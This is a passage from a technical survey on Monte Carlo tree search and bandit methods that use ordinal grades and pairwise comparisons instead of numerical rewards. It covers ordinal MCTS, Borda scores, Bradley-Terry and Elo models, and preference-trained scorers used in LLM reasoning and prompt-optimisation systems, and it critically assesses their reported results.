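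### Is planning with preferences harder in theory?

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* that planning from comparisons doesn't have to be much harder than planning from rewards, despite the exponential growth of preference-based MCTS. They replace the reward function of an MDP with a function that gives the strength of preference between any two state–action pairs, and call the result a *Markov decision contest*. A policy is optimal if, on average over the long run, no other policy is preferred to it.

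They proved that an optimal policy can choose actions from the current state alone, although it may have to choose at random. The proof covers problems in which following any fixed policy eventually leads to a single recurring set of states. For these problems, an exact optimal policy can be found in time polynomial in the number of state–action pairs, as in an ordinary MDP. A problem with 1,000 states and four actions has about 10<sup>602</sup> policies that always take the same action in the same state, but the calculation needs only 5,001 variables.

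This method can't replace tree search in a game like Go, because it needs variables for every state. For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose an algorithm that improves a policy step by step, and they tested a neural-network version on 13 problems. They assume that the planner can look up the strength of any preference. If a judge only named the winner of each pair, the planner would have to estimate that strength from repeated comparisons.

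## Is a ranking of outcomes enough?

If outcomes have ordinal grades, such as poor, fair, good or excellent, a tree search can store the grade of a single simulation and compare it later with any other. It therefore doesn't need the paired simulations that preference-based MCTS uses.

Joppen and Fürnkranz designed ordinal MCTS for this case. Each round follows one path to one simulation, as in ordinary MCTS, and passes the grade up the tree unchanged. Each stored grade can be compared with many others. If two moves have ten results each, the program can compare every result of one with every result of the other, so 20 simulations give 100 comparisons, while duels would give only 10. The 100 comparisons overlap, so they give less information than 100 separate duels, but this method still makes much better use of the simulations.

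Xu, Honda and Sugiyama (2018), in *Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback*, measured this advantage in a bandit problem. In each round, a program chose one way of ranking web pages and received a relevance grade for its top result, on a three- or five-level scale. Their method, which used the grades directly, had much lower regret than RUCB and other dueling algorithms.

The grades must still follow one scale across the whole tree, because the search compares results from distant branches at nodes near the root. A judge who became stricter halfway through the search would make earlier and later grades hard to compare, as would happen with scores.

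### Three moves and four grades

Ordinal MCTS rates a move by how often its results beat those of the other moves at the node. The program estimates the probability that move $a$ beats move $b$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\left[P(o^{<} \mid b) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(o \mid b)\right]$$

Here $P(o \mid a)$ is the share of $a$'s results that have grade $o$, and $P(o^{<} \mid b)$ is the share of $b$'s results with a lower grade. A tie counts as half a win. The average of these probabilities over all the other moves is the move's Borda score, $B(a)$, which takes the place of the average reward in UCT:

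$$B(a) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_a}}$$

Suppose moves A, B and C have five results each:

| Move | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent | Borda score without C | Borda score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | – | 0.25 |

If A and B are the only moves, B has the higher score because it beats A 60 per cent of the time. B also beats C 60 per cent of the time, so its average over both rivals is 0.6. A scores only 0.4 against B, but it beats four of C's five results and ties with the fifth, which gives it 0.9 against C and an average of 0.65. All three moves have the same exploration bonus, so the program picks A next. Adding C, the worst of the three, has reversed the order of the other two, which can't happen with average rewards.

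A new result also changes the scores of moves that the program didn't visit. If B gets another excellent result, its score rises to 0.67, while A's falls to 0.62 and C's to 0.22.

### The numbers behind the Borda score

Writing the Borda score as an ordinary average shows why C matters. Each grade gets a number equal to the share of a move's results that it beats, averaged over all the moves at the node, with ties again counting as half. Averaging these numbers over each move's results ranks the moves in the same order as their Borda scores.

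| | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number with A and B only | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Number with A, B and C | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A always gives a good result. B gives an excellent result 60 per cent of the time and a poor one otherwise. A is therefore the better choice if good lies more than 60 per cent of the way from poor to excellent. It lies 47 per cent of the way without C and 64 per cent of the way with C.

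In the platform game, a programmer had to choose this position for standing still. Ordinal MCTS calculates it from how often each grade occurs among the available moves. The programmer no longer has to invent a number, but an outcome's frequency has little to do with how much better it is than another outcome.

Weng (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, compares every policy with the same reference set of outcomes and prefers the one that beats the reference more often. He shows that this amounts to maximising numerical rewards, where the reference determines the number for each grade of outcome. A fixed reference would give the same numbers throughout a tree. In ordinal MCTS the rival moves serve as the reference, so the numbers differ between nodes and change during the search. Borda scores of 0.7 for a move at one node and 0.6 for a move at another therefore don't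 show which move is better.

### Duplicate moves and cycles

Duplicate moves can also change the winner, as *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) points out. With three identical copies of C, A's score rises to 0.78 while B's stays at 0.60. In a video game, walking into a wall and pressing an unused button might both leave the character standing still, yet they would count as separate rivals.

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* (Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues, 2015) defends the Borda score with an example. One option beats each of the others 51 per cent of the time. A second option loses to the first 51 per cent of the time but always beats the rest. The first is the Condorcet winner, but the second has the higher Borda score and is arguably the better choice.

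Even with grades, moves can beat each other in a cycle, which leaves no Condorcet winner. Suppose X always gets grade 3, Y gets 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1, and Z gets 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 5. Y beats X and X beats Z, each 60 per cent of the time, and Z beats Y 64 per cent of the time. The Borda scores are 0.50 for X, 0.48 for Y and 0.52 for Z, so Z wins narrowly.

Since each move's score depends on its rivals, the program may have to study bad moves closely. In a test by Xu and colleagues, one option always gets the third of four grades, and another gets the second or fourth with equal probability. Each beats the other half the time, so only their results against a third option, the worst one, separate them. The first beats it 75 per cent of the time and the second 67.5 per cent. The program therefore needs accurate estimates for the worst option to identify the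 best.

Xu and colleagues proved that regret can therefore be at least of order $\ln T/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between the best Borda score and another. Joppen and Fürnkranz claim a regret of order $\ln n/\Delta$ for the bandit rule in ordinal MCTS, which is hard to reconcile with this lower bound. Both results are about single bandit problems, and the convergence proofs for UCT don't cover a search that uses Borda scores.

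### Seven video games

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested ordinal MCTS on seven video games with budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 simulated moves, which made 28 problems. For each tree search, they tried 36 combinations of simulation length and exploration constant, ran every combination 40 times on each problem, and kept the best combination. They ranked the programs by win rate, using points to break ties.

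Ordinal MCTS had an average rank of 1.6, ordinary MCTS 2.5 and preference-based MCTS 3.5. YOLOBOT, a specialised program that had won several competitions, averaged 2.6, although its designers had built it for very short thinking times.

On win rate alone, ordinal and ordinary MCTS were much closer. Ordinal MCTS was ahead on seven problems, including all four budgets of Chase, and level on 15. Ordinary MCTS won more often on these six:

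| Game | Budget | Ordinal MCTS | Ordinary MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaws | 500 | 85% | 90% |
| Jaws | 1,000 | 92.5% | 95% |
| Boulderchase | 10,000 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Whackamole | 250 | 97.5% | 100% |
| Zelda | 500 | 62.5% | 75% |
| Zelda | 1,000 | 80% | 85% |

With 40 runs, no single difference in win rate between the two programs is significant. But ordinal MCTS scored more points on all 15 problems where they won equally often, so its better rank comes mostly from points. For example, in Whackamole, where the player collects mushrooms and avoids a cat, both programs won every game with the largest budget, but ordinal MCTS averaged 72.5 points and ordinary MCTS 44.4.

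Across all 28 problems, ordinal MCTS was significantly better than the other two methods. The test treated the problems as independent, although they came from only seven games, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

Choosing the best of 36 settings for each problem inflates the results of all the programs, but it doesn't explain the difference between them. Joppen and Fürnkranz also compared fixed settings across all the games. Ordinal MCTS with five-move simulations and any of the exploration constants they tried above zero ranked higher than ordinary MCTS with any of its settings.

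The reward numbers may explain more. Ordinary MCTS used the mapping described earlier, in which points can change the reward by only a third of its range within each result. If a game allows 100 points, one more mushroom adds about 0.003 to the reward, and the exploration bonus easily outweighs that. In a Borda score, a result that is better by one mushroom counts as a full win. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that ordinary MCTS would probably do better with a carefully tuned mapping, but they consider not needing one an advantage of their method.

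The 2019 version also included the variant of MCTS that rescales rewards at each node. It did no better than ordinary MCTS, as both had an average rank of 3.1 among six programs, compared with 1.9 for ordinal MCTS. However, rescaling helps little at a node where some simulations ended in a loss and others in an unfinished game. The gap between those two results takes up most of the range, so a one-point difference remains tiny.

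### The cost of storing grades

Joppen and Fürnkranz's program took 3 to 20 times as long to update the Borda score as to update an average, depending on the number of grades and moves. They limited each program by the number of simulated moves instead of time, so this extra work didn't count against ordinal MCTS. Simulating a move in these games takes long enough that the program as a whole slows down much less. The slowdown could matter more in a game with very fast simulations.

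If scores can take any value, nearly every result becomes a new grade and the stored lists keep growing. Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, solve this by sorting results into buckets. An ordinal scale has no distances, so they can't merge grades that are close together and instead try to keep the buckets equally full. A node starts with one bucket. As results come in, the program splits the fullest bucket at the median of its last three results, keeping the total below $k \ln t$ after $t$ results. With $k = 2$, the limit after 1,000 results is about 14 buckets.

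They tested this on three of the video games, adding random noise to the rewards so that almost no reward occurred twice. The buckets made no significant difference to how well ordinal MCTS played. But when the noise had a standard deviation of 10, ordinary MCTS won almost no games, while ordinal MCTS still won 60 to 90 per cent of its games of Jaws. This is likely in part because noise of this size outweighs the exploration bonus when the program averages rewards, whereas a Borda score is always between 0 and 1.

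Ordinal MCTS did worse in Zelda, where the player needs a key to win. The key is worth one point and killing an enemy is worth two, so with heavy noise the program often failed to get the key.

The Borda score can also replace average rewards outside tree search. *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) uses it in programs that learn by trial and error. In Acrobot, a task in which a jointed arm has to swing upwards, the ordinal and numerical versions of a neural-network program both won nearly every game after 1,000 practice games. The researchers then subtracted the lowest reward from all the rewards and divided them by 100. After this change, the numerical program won only 60 per cent of its games, while the ordinal program's grades stayed the same. The change keeps the distances between rewards in proportion, so the experiment shows that the ordinal program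 doesn't depend on the zero or the unit of the rewards, but it doesn't test whether distances are useful.

### A treatment that kills 49 patients in 100

Counting wins ignores how much better or worse one outcome is than another. Suppose a treatment cures 51 per cent of patients and kills the rest, and untreated patients stay the same. The treatment has a Borda score of 0.51 and doing nothing has 0.49, so the program chooses the treatment. For the same reason, it would never buy a lottery ticket with less than a 50 per cent chance of winning, however large the prize.

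Joppen and Fürnkranz raise this objection themselves. They reply that a program with no information about distances has no reason to treat death as worse than a cure is good. For cases where people do want to treat it that way, they propose a hierarchy of grades. With two levels, the program chooses a treatment like this:

1. It distinguishes only between dead and alive, and finds the treatment that does best on this coarse scale.
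2. It drops every treatment that is significantly worse than this one.
3. It compares the remaining treatments using all the grades.

The second step uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which needs only the order of the results. For treatments $a$ and $b$ with $n_a$ and $n_b$ patients, the program calculates

$$z = \frac{\left(P(a \succ b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) n_a n_b}{\sqrt{n_a n_b (n_a + n_b + 1)/12}}$$

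and drops $b$ if $z$ is above a chosen threshold. For instance, suppose each treatment has had 20 patients, and $b$ has killed four of them while $a$ has killed none. On the coarse scale, $a$ beats $b$ with probability 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, which gives a $z$ of 1.08. Joppen and Fürnkranz set the threshold at 0.65, so the program drops $b$. Medical researchers usually require at least 1.64.

They tested the hierarchy on a bandit problem with four options. Death scored 0 and perfect health scored 1:

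- a treatment that kills 20 per cent of patients and gives the others perfect health;
- a treatment that kills 80 per cent and gives the others perfect health;
- no treatment, which always scores 0.6;
- a mild treatment, which always scores 0.7.

Each program treated 500 patients per run, and the results are averages over 20 runs. The table shows each program's results at the exploration constant that gave it the highest average health, along with its lowest number of deaths at any constant.

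| Program | Highest average health | Deaths at that setting | Fewest deaths at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB with average rewards | 0.78 | 80 | 42 |
| UCB with Borda scores | 0.78 | 84 | 40 |
| MultiSBM (comparisons) | 0.73 | 67 | 55 |
| Borda scores with hierarchy | 0.70 | 3 | 2 |

The hierarchy nearly eliminated deaths, and average health was close to the mild treatment's 0.7. With the largest exploration constant, however, 33 patients still died because the program kept trying the dangerous treatments.

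The scoring gave the programs without a hierarchy little incentive to avoid deaths. The first treatment has the highest average score of the four, 0.8, and the highest Borda score. If death had scored −1, the treatment's average would have been 0.6, and ordinary UCB would also have favoured the mild treatment. But no single penalty works for every set of treatments. At −1, a treatment that kills 10 per cent of patients and fully cures the rest would still average 0.8. Joppen and Fürnkranz are therefore right that giving strict priority to avoiding deaths requires more than one number per outcome.

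### Does the hierarchy bring distances back?

By putting death on its own level, the programmer adds some information that the ranking doesn't contain, and Joppen and Fürnkranz describe the levels as a way to define distances. But the programmer can put avoiding death first without deciding how many cures make up for one death, which is much easier than choosing a full set of numbers.

A strict hierarchy rules out any such trade-off. Weng considers similar orderings and doubts that people would always want them. Under such an ordering, a treatment that saves one more patient in a million would rank above one that makes all the survivors much healthier.

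The significance test softens this, but it also makes the number of deaths the program accepts in return for better health depend partly on how much data it has. Suppose one treatment kills 1 per cent of patients and another kills none. With a threshold of 0.65, the program typically needs about 2,800 patients on each before the difference counts as significant. After 2,000 patients each, it would probably keep both treatments and might choose the deadlier one because its survivors are healthier. After 4,000 each, it would probably reject the deadlier one, even though the death rates are the same.

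Programmers can also express caution by comparing quantiles, such as the median or the grade that separates the worst tenth of results from the rest. Weng proposed this for planning in *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, and *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits with 1-bit Feedback* (2025) describes several bandit methods based on quantiles. A quantile depends only on a move's own results, so adding another move can't reverse the order of two existing ones. In the four-treatment experiment, a program that compared treatments by the worst-tenth grade would choose the mild treatment, because the first treatment kills more than a tenth of its patients.

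But a quantile ignores how often anything worse happens. Xu and colleagues compare two medicines that cause no side effects in 99.5 per cent of patients. One has severe side effects in 0.2 per cent and the other in 0.3 per cent, and the remaining patients have moderate ones. The first medicine is clearly better, and its Borda score is higher. A quantile separates the two only if it lies between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, and a programmer would have to know the rates beforehand to choose one in that range.

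## Can comparisons be turned into a common scale?

Ordinal MCTS needs a grade for every outcome, and preference-based MCTS needs two outcomes at every node. A program can avoid both requirements if it first uses comparisons to estimate a numerical score for each candidate. It can then search as usual, with one simulation per round and an average at every node.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose readers prefer translation A to translation B with odds of 2 to 1, and B to C with odds of 3 to 1. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that odds multiply along such a chain. Readers should then prefer A to C with odds of 6 to 1.

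Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the logarithm of the odds that item $i$ beats item $j$, the assumption is

$$\ell_{ik} = \ell_{ij} + \ell_{jk}$$

Now pick any item $r$ as a reference and call $\theta_i = \ell_{ir}$ the *strength* of item $i$. Since $\ell_{rj} = -\ell_{jr}$, the log-odds for any pair are

$$\ln\frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)} = \ell_{ir} + \ell_{rj} = \theta_i - \theta_j$$

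Solving for the probability gives the usual form of the model:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

With C's strength set to 0, B's is ln 3 = 1.10 and A's is ln 6 = 1.79. A hundred translations form 4,950 pairs, but the model describes all of them with 99 differences in strength.

To estimate the strengths from data, a program looks for the values that make the observed results most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, the logarithm of that probability (the log-likelihood) is

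$$\ln L = \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij} \ln P(i \succ j)$$

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each strength is zero. With $n_{ij}$ comparisons between $i$ and $j$, this means

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, P(i \succ j)$$

so every item wins exactly as often in total as the model expects.

Suppose A wins 8 of 12 comparisons with B, and B wins 9 of 12 with C. If A also wins 12 of 14 against C, the strengths above fit perfectly. If A wins only 7 of 14, the results no longer agree with each other and the model has to compromise:

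| | A against B | B against C | A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed share of wins | 67% | 75% | 50% |
| Fitted probability | 52% | 60% | 62% |

The strengths are now 0.51 for A, 0.42 for B and 0 for C. A's expected total is 15 wins, the same as its actual total, but the expected numbers of wins over B and over C differ from the actual ones.

### What the strengths leave open

Adding 5 to every strength leaves all the differences the same, so it doesn't change any probability. The comparisons therefore determine the strengths only up to an added constant, and the programmer can set one strength, or the average, to 0. This choice doesn't affect a search where every simulation ends in a single score, because UCB1 makes the same choices when a constant is added to every score.

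The comparisons must also connect the candidates. If readers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, a program can add 100 to the scores of both A and B without changing the likelihood. Connecting $n$ candidates takes at least $n - 1$ comparisons. If readers compare each candidate in a tree only with its siblings, the scores in each group of siblings are shifted by a separate unknown constant, so a program can't determine which group is better.

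Even connected comparisons may not give finite strength estimates. If A and B have won every comparison with C and D, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap between the two groups widens. This happens often early in a search, when a new candidate may have won its only comparison. Programmers can prevent it by adding a penalty for extreme strengths.

The distance between two outcomes' strengths measures how reliably a judge prefers one to the other. This can differ from how much better that outcome is, which is what the search needs. Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023), in *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, give the example of a user who values three outcomes at 0.1, 0.2 and 10. The user's choices between them don't show that the second gap is far larger than the first.

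In the platform game, jumping led to progress 70 per cent of the time and to death otherwise. Suppose a judge prefers standing still to death 95 per cent of the time, and progress to standing still 95 per cent of the time. Standing still then lies halfway between death and progress, and a search that averages strengths will jump. If the two figures are instead 99 and 80 per cent, standing still lies 77 per cent of the way from death to progress, and the search will stand still, even though the judge's view of the risk may be the same in both cases.

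### Elo ratings

Chess ratings use the same model in a different unit. In the system named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a player with rating $R_A$ has an expected score against a player with rating $R_B$ of

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of Bradley-Terry strength is worth about 174 points.

Elo updates the ratings after every game. If $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the slope of that game's log-likelihood with respect to A's strength is $S_A - E_A$. The update moves A's rating a small step in that direction,

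$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

and moves B's rating by the same amount the other way. With $K = 32$, a player rated 1600 who beats one rated 1400 gains about 8 points, but loses 24 if the weaker player wins.

The program can discard each result once it has updated the ratings, which is convenient when a search keeps adding candidates. But the ratings never fully settle, because each new game can move a rating by up to $K$ points. They also depend on the order of the games, unlike strengths fitted to all the results together.

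### Learning what a user wants

Dann and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model in pref-MCTS, a planner for software agents that pursue several goals at once. For example, a household robot may have to wash the dishes and vacuum the floor. Some users only care when both jobs are finished, while others want clean dishes by breakfast. The planner learns such preferences from the user's choices between pairs of possible outcomes.

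A user can't judge every simulation, so the program trains a neural network on a small number of answers. The network takes a list of facts about an outcome, such as when each job finished, and returns a strength. Training maximises the log-likelihood above. The network scores each outcome separately, so reversing the order of a pair can't change its prediction.

The search then applies UCB1 to the average strength of the simulations through each node. The scale of the learned strengths depends on the training data, so the program shifts and rescales them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a fixed set of outcomes. This lets the same exploration constant work for different users. After each batch of answers, the program retrains the network and plans new schedules to ask about.

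Dann and colleagues first tested this with simulated users, each with a hidden scoring formula. When the formula gave each goal a fixed weight, pref-MCTS needed about 80 comparisons to match a planner that was given the formula. When the weights depended on circumstances, it needed about 250 and still performed slightly worse than that planner.

When the score depended on how quickly the program achieved each goal, asking for 100 comparisons at a time worked much worse than asking for 5 or 25. The first schedules came from a planner that ignored speed, so a large first batch contained few good examples. Wrong answers had little effect on performance until they made up about 10 to 15 per cent of the total. At 25 per cent, the program still did better than a planner that maximised the number of goals.

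Ten people then used the program to direct an automated player in a simplified *Super Mario World*. After ten comparisons, all ten preferred the program's games to those of the planner that maximised the number of goals, seven of them strongly. This was an easy test, because the participants were colleagues and students and the other planner did not take their preferences into account.

The program needed no ground truth except the user's own answers, but the list of facts must include everything the user cares about. If the list left out noise, for example, the network couldn't learn that a user dislikes vacuuming at night.

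### When preferences form a cycle

Suppose a reader judges stories by plot, style and humour, and prefers whichever of two stories is better on at least two of these. From best to worst, the stories rank A, B, C for plot, B, C, A for style and C, A, B for humour. The reader then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

No set of strengths can reproduce this cycle, because A's strength would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If each story beats the next with odds of 2 to 1, the three log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.08, whereas differences in strength around a cycle always sum to 0. The best fit gives all three the same strength, so it predicts even odds for every pair, and more comparisons won't improve it.

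Elo ratings don't help either. If all three stories start at 1500 and meet once each in the order given, with $K = 32$, A ends at 1498.5, B at 1500.7 and C at 1500.8. The small differences come only from the order of the comparisons.

A search that passes winners up a tree does pick one of the stories, but its choice depends on which two it pairs first:

| First comparison | Winner | Overall winner after meeting the third story |
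|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | C |
| B and C | B | A |
| C and A | C | B |

The story that is left out of the first comparison always wins. If A and B are siblings and C is in another branch, C wins at the root regardless of its merits.

Cycles can also come from a judge's mistakes. A language model may favor whichever text it reads first. A judge that always picks the first text will produce a cycle if it reads A before B, B before C and C before A in three separate comparisons.

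Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, guard against this by having a language model judge every pair in both orders, several times. They keep only pairs with a consistent winner and fit a Bradley-Terry scorer to 103,000 of them. They also keep only reasoning that led to a verified answer, so they need ground truth to select the data. Keeping only consistent pairs removes errors caused by the order of presentation, but not cycles like the reader's, where every pair has a consistent winner.

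### Ranking solutions in LLaMA-Berry

*LLaMA-Berry* turns comparisons into ranks without fitting strengths. It works on mathematics problems, and each node in its tree is a complete solution. To extend a node, a language model criticises the solution and writes an improved one. A second, smaller model then compares solutions by answering whether the first of two is better, and the program scores them like this:

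1. It fills a win-loss matrix, entering a 1 wherever the model gives a solution at least a 50 per cent chance of being better than another.
2. If one solution beats a second and the second beats a third, it also records a win for the first over the third.
3. It counts how many solutions each one beats in the completed matrix. This is the "enhanced Borda count".
4. It breaks ties by looking at the model's probabilities for the tied solutions.
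5. It converts the ranks to evenly spaced scores from 1 for the best solution to 0 for the worst.

With five solutions, the scores are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A node's score makes up 90 per cent of its value, and a comparison with its neighbours in the tree makes up the rest. UCT uses these values to select the next solution to improve. When a new solution arrives, its parent's value moves a tenth of the way towards the new solution's value.

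The second step can make a single error much worse. Suppose the model ranks ten solutions consistently, except that it picks the worst one over the best. A chain of wins then leads from every solution to every other, so all ten get the same count, and the tie-break has to produce the entire ranking from the same inconsistent comparisons. In a plain count of wins, the error would only lower the best solution's count from 9 to 8 and raise the worst solution's from 0 to 1. If the model names exactly one winner for every pair, the second step changes the matrix only when the comparisons contain a cycle.

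The scores also depend on which solutions the program has found so far. The best of five solutions scores 1, but if the program then finds four better ones, the same solution scores only 0.5. A parent whose value already includes the earlier score keeps part of it, so its value mixes results from two scales.

Using 16 solutions per problem, *LLaMA-Berry* solved 96.1 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. When the language model rated its own solutions instead, the same search solved 81.4 per cent of GSM8K and 2 of the AIME problems. A problem seems to count as solved if any of the 16 solutions is right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, the program reached 92.4 per cent, compared with 78.0 for OpenAI's much stronger o1, but 16 random guesses would include the right option 99 per cent of the time.

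Results based on a majority vote are easier to compare. All three methods here used the same language model:

| Method | Solutions | GSM8K | GSMHard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solutions | 128 | 84.7% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| rStar, an earlier tree search | 32 | 88.7% | 33.4% | 38.3% |
| *LLaMA-Berry* | 16 | 88.1% | 31.5% | 39.6% |

*LLaMA-Berry* does about as well as rStar with half as many solutions. But its comparison model was trained on 7.8 million examples built from known answers and human marks for individual steps, so it needed ground truth in training, though not during the search. The experiments also don't show that comparisons work better than scores, because the comparison model was tested against an untrained self-rating rather than a scorer trained on the same data.

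### From noisy search values to pairs

rStar-Math, which Guan and colleagues published in 2025, starts with numbers and converts them into comparisons. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, describe the approach and use it in an experiment of their own. MCTS first explores problems with known answers and values each solution step by the share of its continuations that end in a right answer, on a scale from −1 for none to 1 for all.

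With only a few continuations per step, a step's exact value is unreliable. If a step succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its value after 8 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.35. A step that succeeds 50 per cent of the time will look better than this one in about a quarter of cases. But a step that succeeds 20 per cent of the time will look better than one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time in only about one case in 700. So the order of two steps is trustworthy if their values are far apart.

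rStar-Math therefore pairs high-value steps with low-value ones, discards the numbers and trains a scorer on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. As Lee and colleagues report, this made its mathematical reasoning more accurate than training the scorer to predict the values themselves. Since the values come from known answers, the method needs ground truth in training.

The finished scorer rates each step by itself, like the network in pref-MCTS. The model in *LLaMA-Berry* reads two solutions at a time, so covering every pair among 16 solutions takes 120 comparisons, whereas rating them separately takes 16 ratings. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes separate ratings as more suitable when each candidate needs its own score, and direct comparisons when only relative quality matters.

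### When do pairs beat scores?

Lee and colleagues study this choice for a programmer who already has numerical scores. The programmer can train a scorer to predict each score, or to predict the difference between two scores for the same problem. They assume that the score of answer $a$ to problem $x$ has two parts:

$$r(x,a) = f(x,a) + b(x)$$

Here $f$ is what the scorer should learn, and $b$ is an error that affects all answers to a problem equally. In the difference between two answers, $b$ cancels out:

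$$r(x,a) - r(x,a') = f(x,a) - f(x,a')$$

Suppose a grader is harsh on geometry and gives 4 and 3 to two geometry answers, but 9 and 8 to two algebra answers of matching quality. A scorer trained on the scores may learn to penalize diagrams, while one trained on the differences is given a gap of 1 in both cases.

However, differences provide no information about features that all answers to a problem share. In a simulated test, each method had data on 200 situations with eight actions each. An action's value depended on one feature with two versions, one of which appeared only 2 per cent of the time, so about 15 per cent of the situations contained a useful comparison. Without any situation-wide error, learning the scores led to slightly better decisions than learning the differences, with a regret 0.004 lower. Learning the differences gave a regret 0.019 lower with a moderate error and 0.249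 lower with the largest error. When the rarer version never appeared, learning the differences could not capture its effect, and the regret was up to 0.839 higher than from learning the scores.

Results were also mixed in a test with real language-model answers. Three existing reward models supplied the scores, and the researchers trained simple scorers to pick the best of 1,000 answers to each question. Learning differences had no consistent advantage when each training question had fewer than 64 scored answers. With at least 64, it was clearly better for all three reward models, and with 512 it reduced regret by 10 to 24 per cent.

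Lee and colleagues also used both kinds of scorer to guide MCTS on 100 competition problems, with preference pairs in place of numerical differences. With a simple linear scorer, pairs led to 16 correct answers and scores to 15. With a small neural network, pairs led to 13 and scores to 10. They count this as additional evidence for pairs, but the differences are too small to show which method is better, and they ran each search with only one random seed. Even if the two neural-network searches differed on just three problems, all three would favour the same method by chance one time in four.

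Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *MASPRM*, report a larger comparison. Their program has several language-model agents work on a question in turn, for example a planner, a solver and a verifier, and MCTS searches over their messages. The scorer learned from searches on questions with known answers, so this method also needed ground truth in training. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly:

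| Scorer size and training | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, scores | 65.5% | 44.1% | 67.6% | 41.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, pairs | 69.8% | 47.3% | 68.8% | 42.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, scores | 73.3% | 50.6% | 74.9% | 44.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, pairs | 82.9% | 51.8% | 75.2% | 45.5% |

Pairs were ahead in all eight cases, by 0.3 to 9.6 percentage points. The largest gain, on GSM8K, is far outside the margin of error because the test has 1,319 questions, but the 0.3-point gain on LogiQA is only about two questions.

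Yazdani and colleagues also selected the training examples differently for the two kinds of scorer. For the pairs, they removed duplicate messages and matched as many as four of the best continuations with as many as four of the worst. For the scores, they used every step on the completed paths. The advantage may therefore come partly from clearer examples. A fair test would train both scorers on the same examples.

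All of these pairs consist of siblings, meaning alternative messages at the same point in a conversation. If one plan is sound and another hopeless, the scorer can learn from such pairs which message is best after each plan, but not that the first plan is better. MCTS still averages these scores across branches. The training doesn't guarantee a common scale, but the same network scores every branch, so it may learn a roughly common one anyway, and the GSM8K results suggest that such a scale can be good enough.

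## How well does tree search work with comparisons and no ground truth?

The scorers in *LLaMA-Berry*, rStar-Math and *MASPRM* all learned from questions with known answers. To test whether tree search can work without any ground truth, researchers need a task where the program never gets the right answers but they can check the result afterwards. Prompt optimisation, the search for better prompts, is such a task.

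If a program has questions with known answers, it can score a prompt by the share of them the model answers correctly with it. Without known answers, it could reward agreement with the majority answer, as Chen and colleagues did in training, but that doesn't work for stories or emails. The program can instead run two prompts on the same question and ask another model, the judge, which answer is better.

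### PromptAgent searches with labels

*PromptAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced MCTS to prompt optimisation. Each node in its tree is a complete prompt. To extend a node, the program collects questions that the model got wrong with that prompt, and a stronger model analyses the errors and rewrites the prompt. The reward for the new prompt is its accuracy on a separate set of labelled questions.

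A simulation is a series of further rewrites of the prompt. At each level the program writes several new versions, keeps the one with the highest reward and continues from there until it reaches a depth limit. The value of a rewrite is the total reward from that point to the end of the path, averaged over all paths through it. If the three rewrites on a path score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the total for the first rewrite on that path is 1.8.

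On six reasoning tasks, GPT-3.5 answered 80.2 per cent of questions correctly with these prompts, compared with 51.3 per cent with prompts written by people and 69.0 per cent with those of an earlier optimiser. To test whether the tree search itself mattered, Wang and colleagues changed only the search method on five tasks, keeping the rewriting method and the number of prompts the same. MCTS averaged 75.4 per cent, greedy search 69.8, beam search 69.7 and random sampling 63.5. This is good evidence that tree search helps when it has a real measure of success.

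*Optimizing Prompt Sequences using Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Based Optimization* (2025) describes another tree search that depends on an outside check. The search looks for a series of prompts that leads a language model to write code for an engineering problem, then runs the code to see whether the solution is feasible and how good it is.

### Label-free methods without a tree

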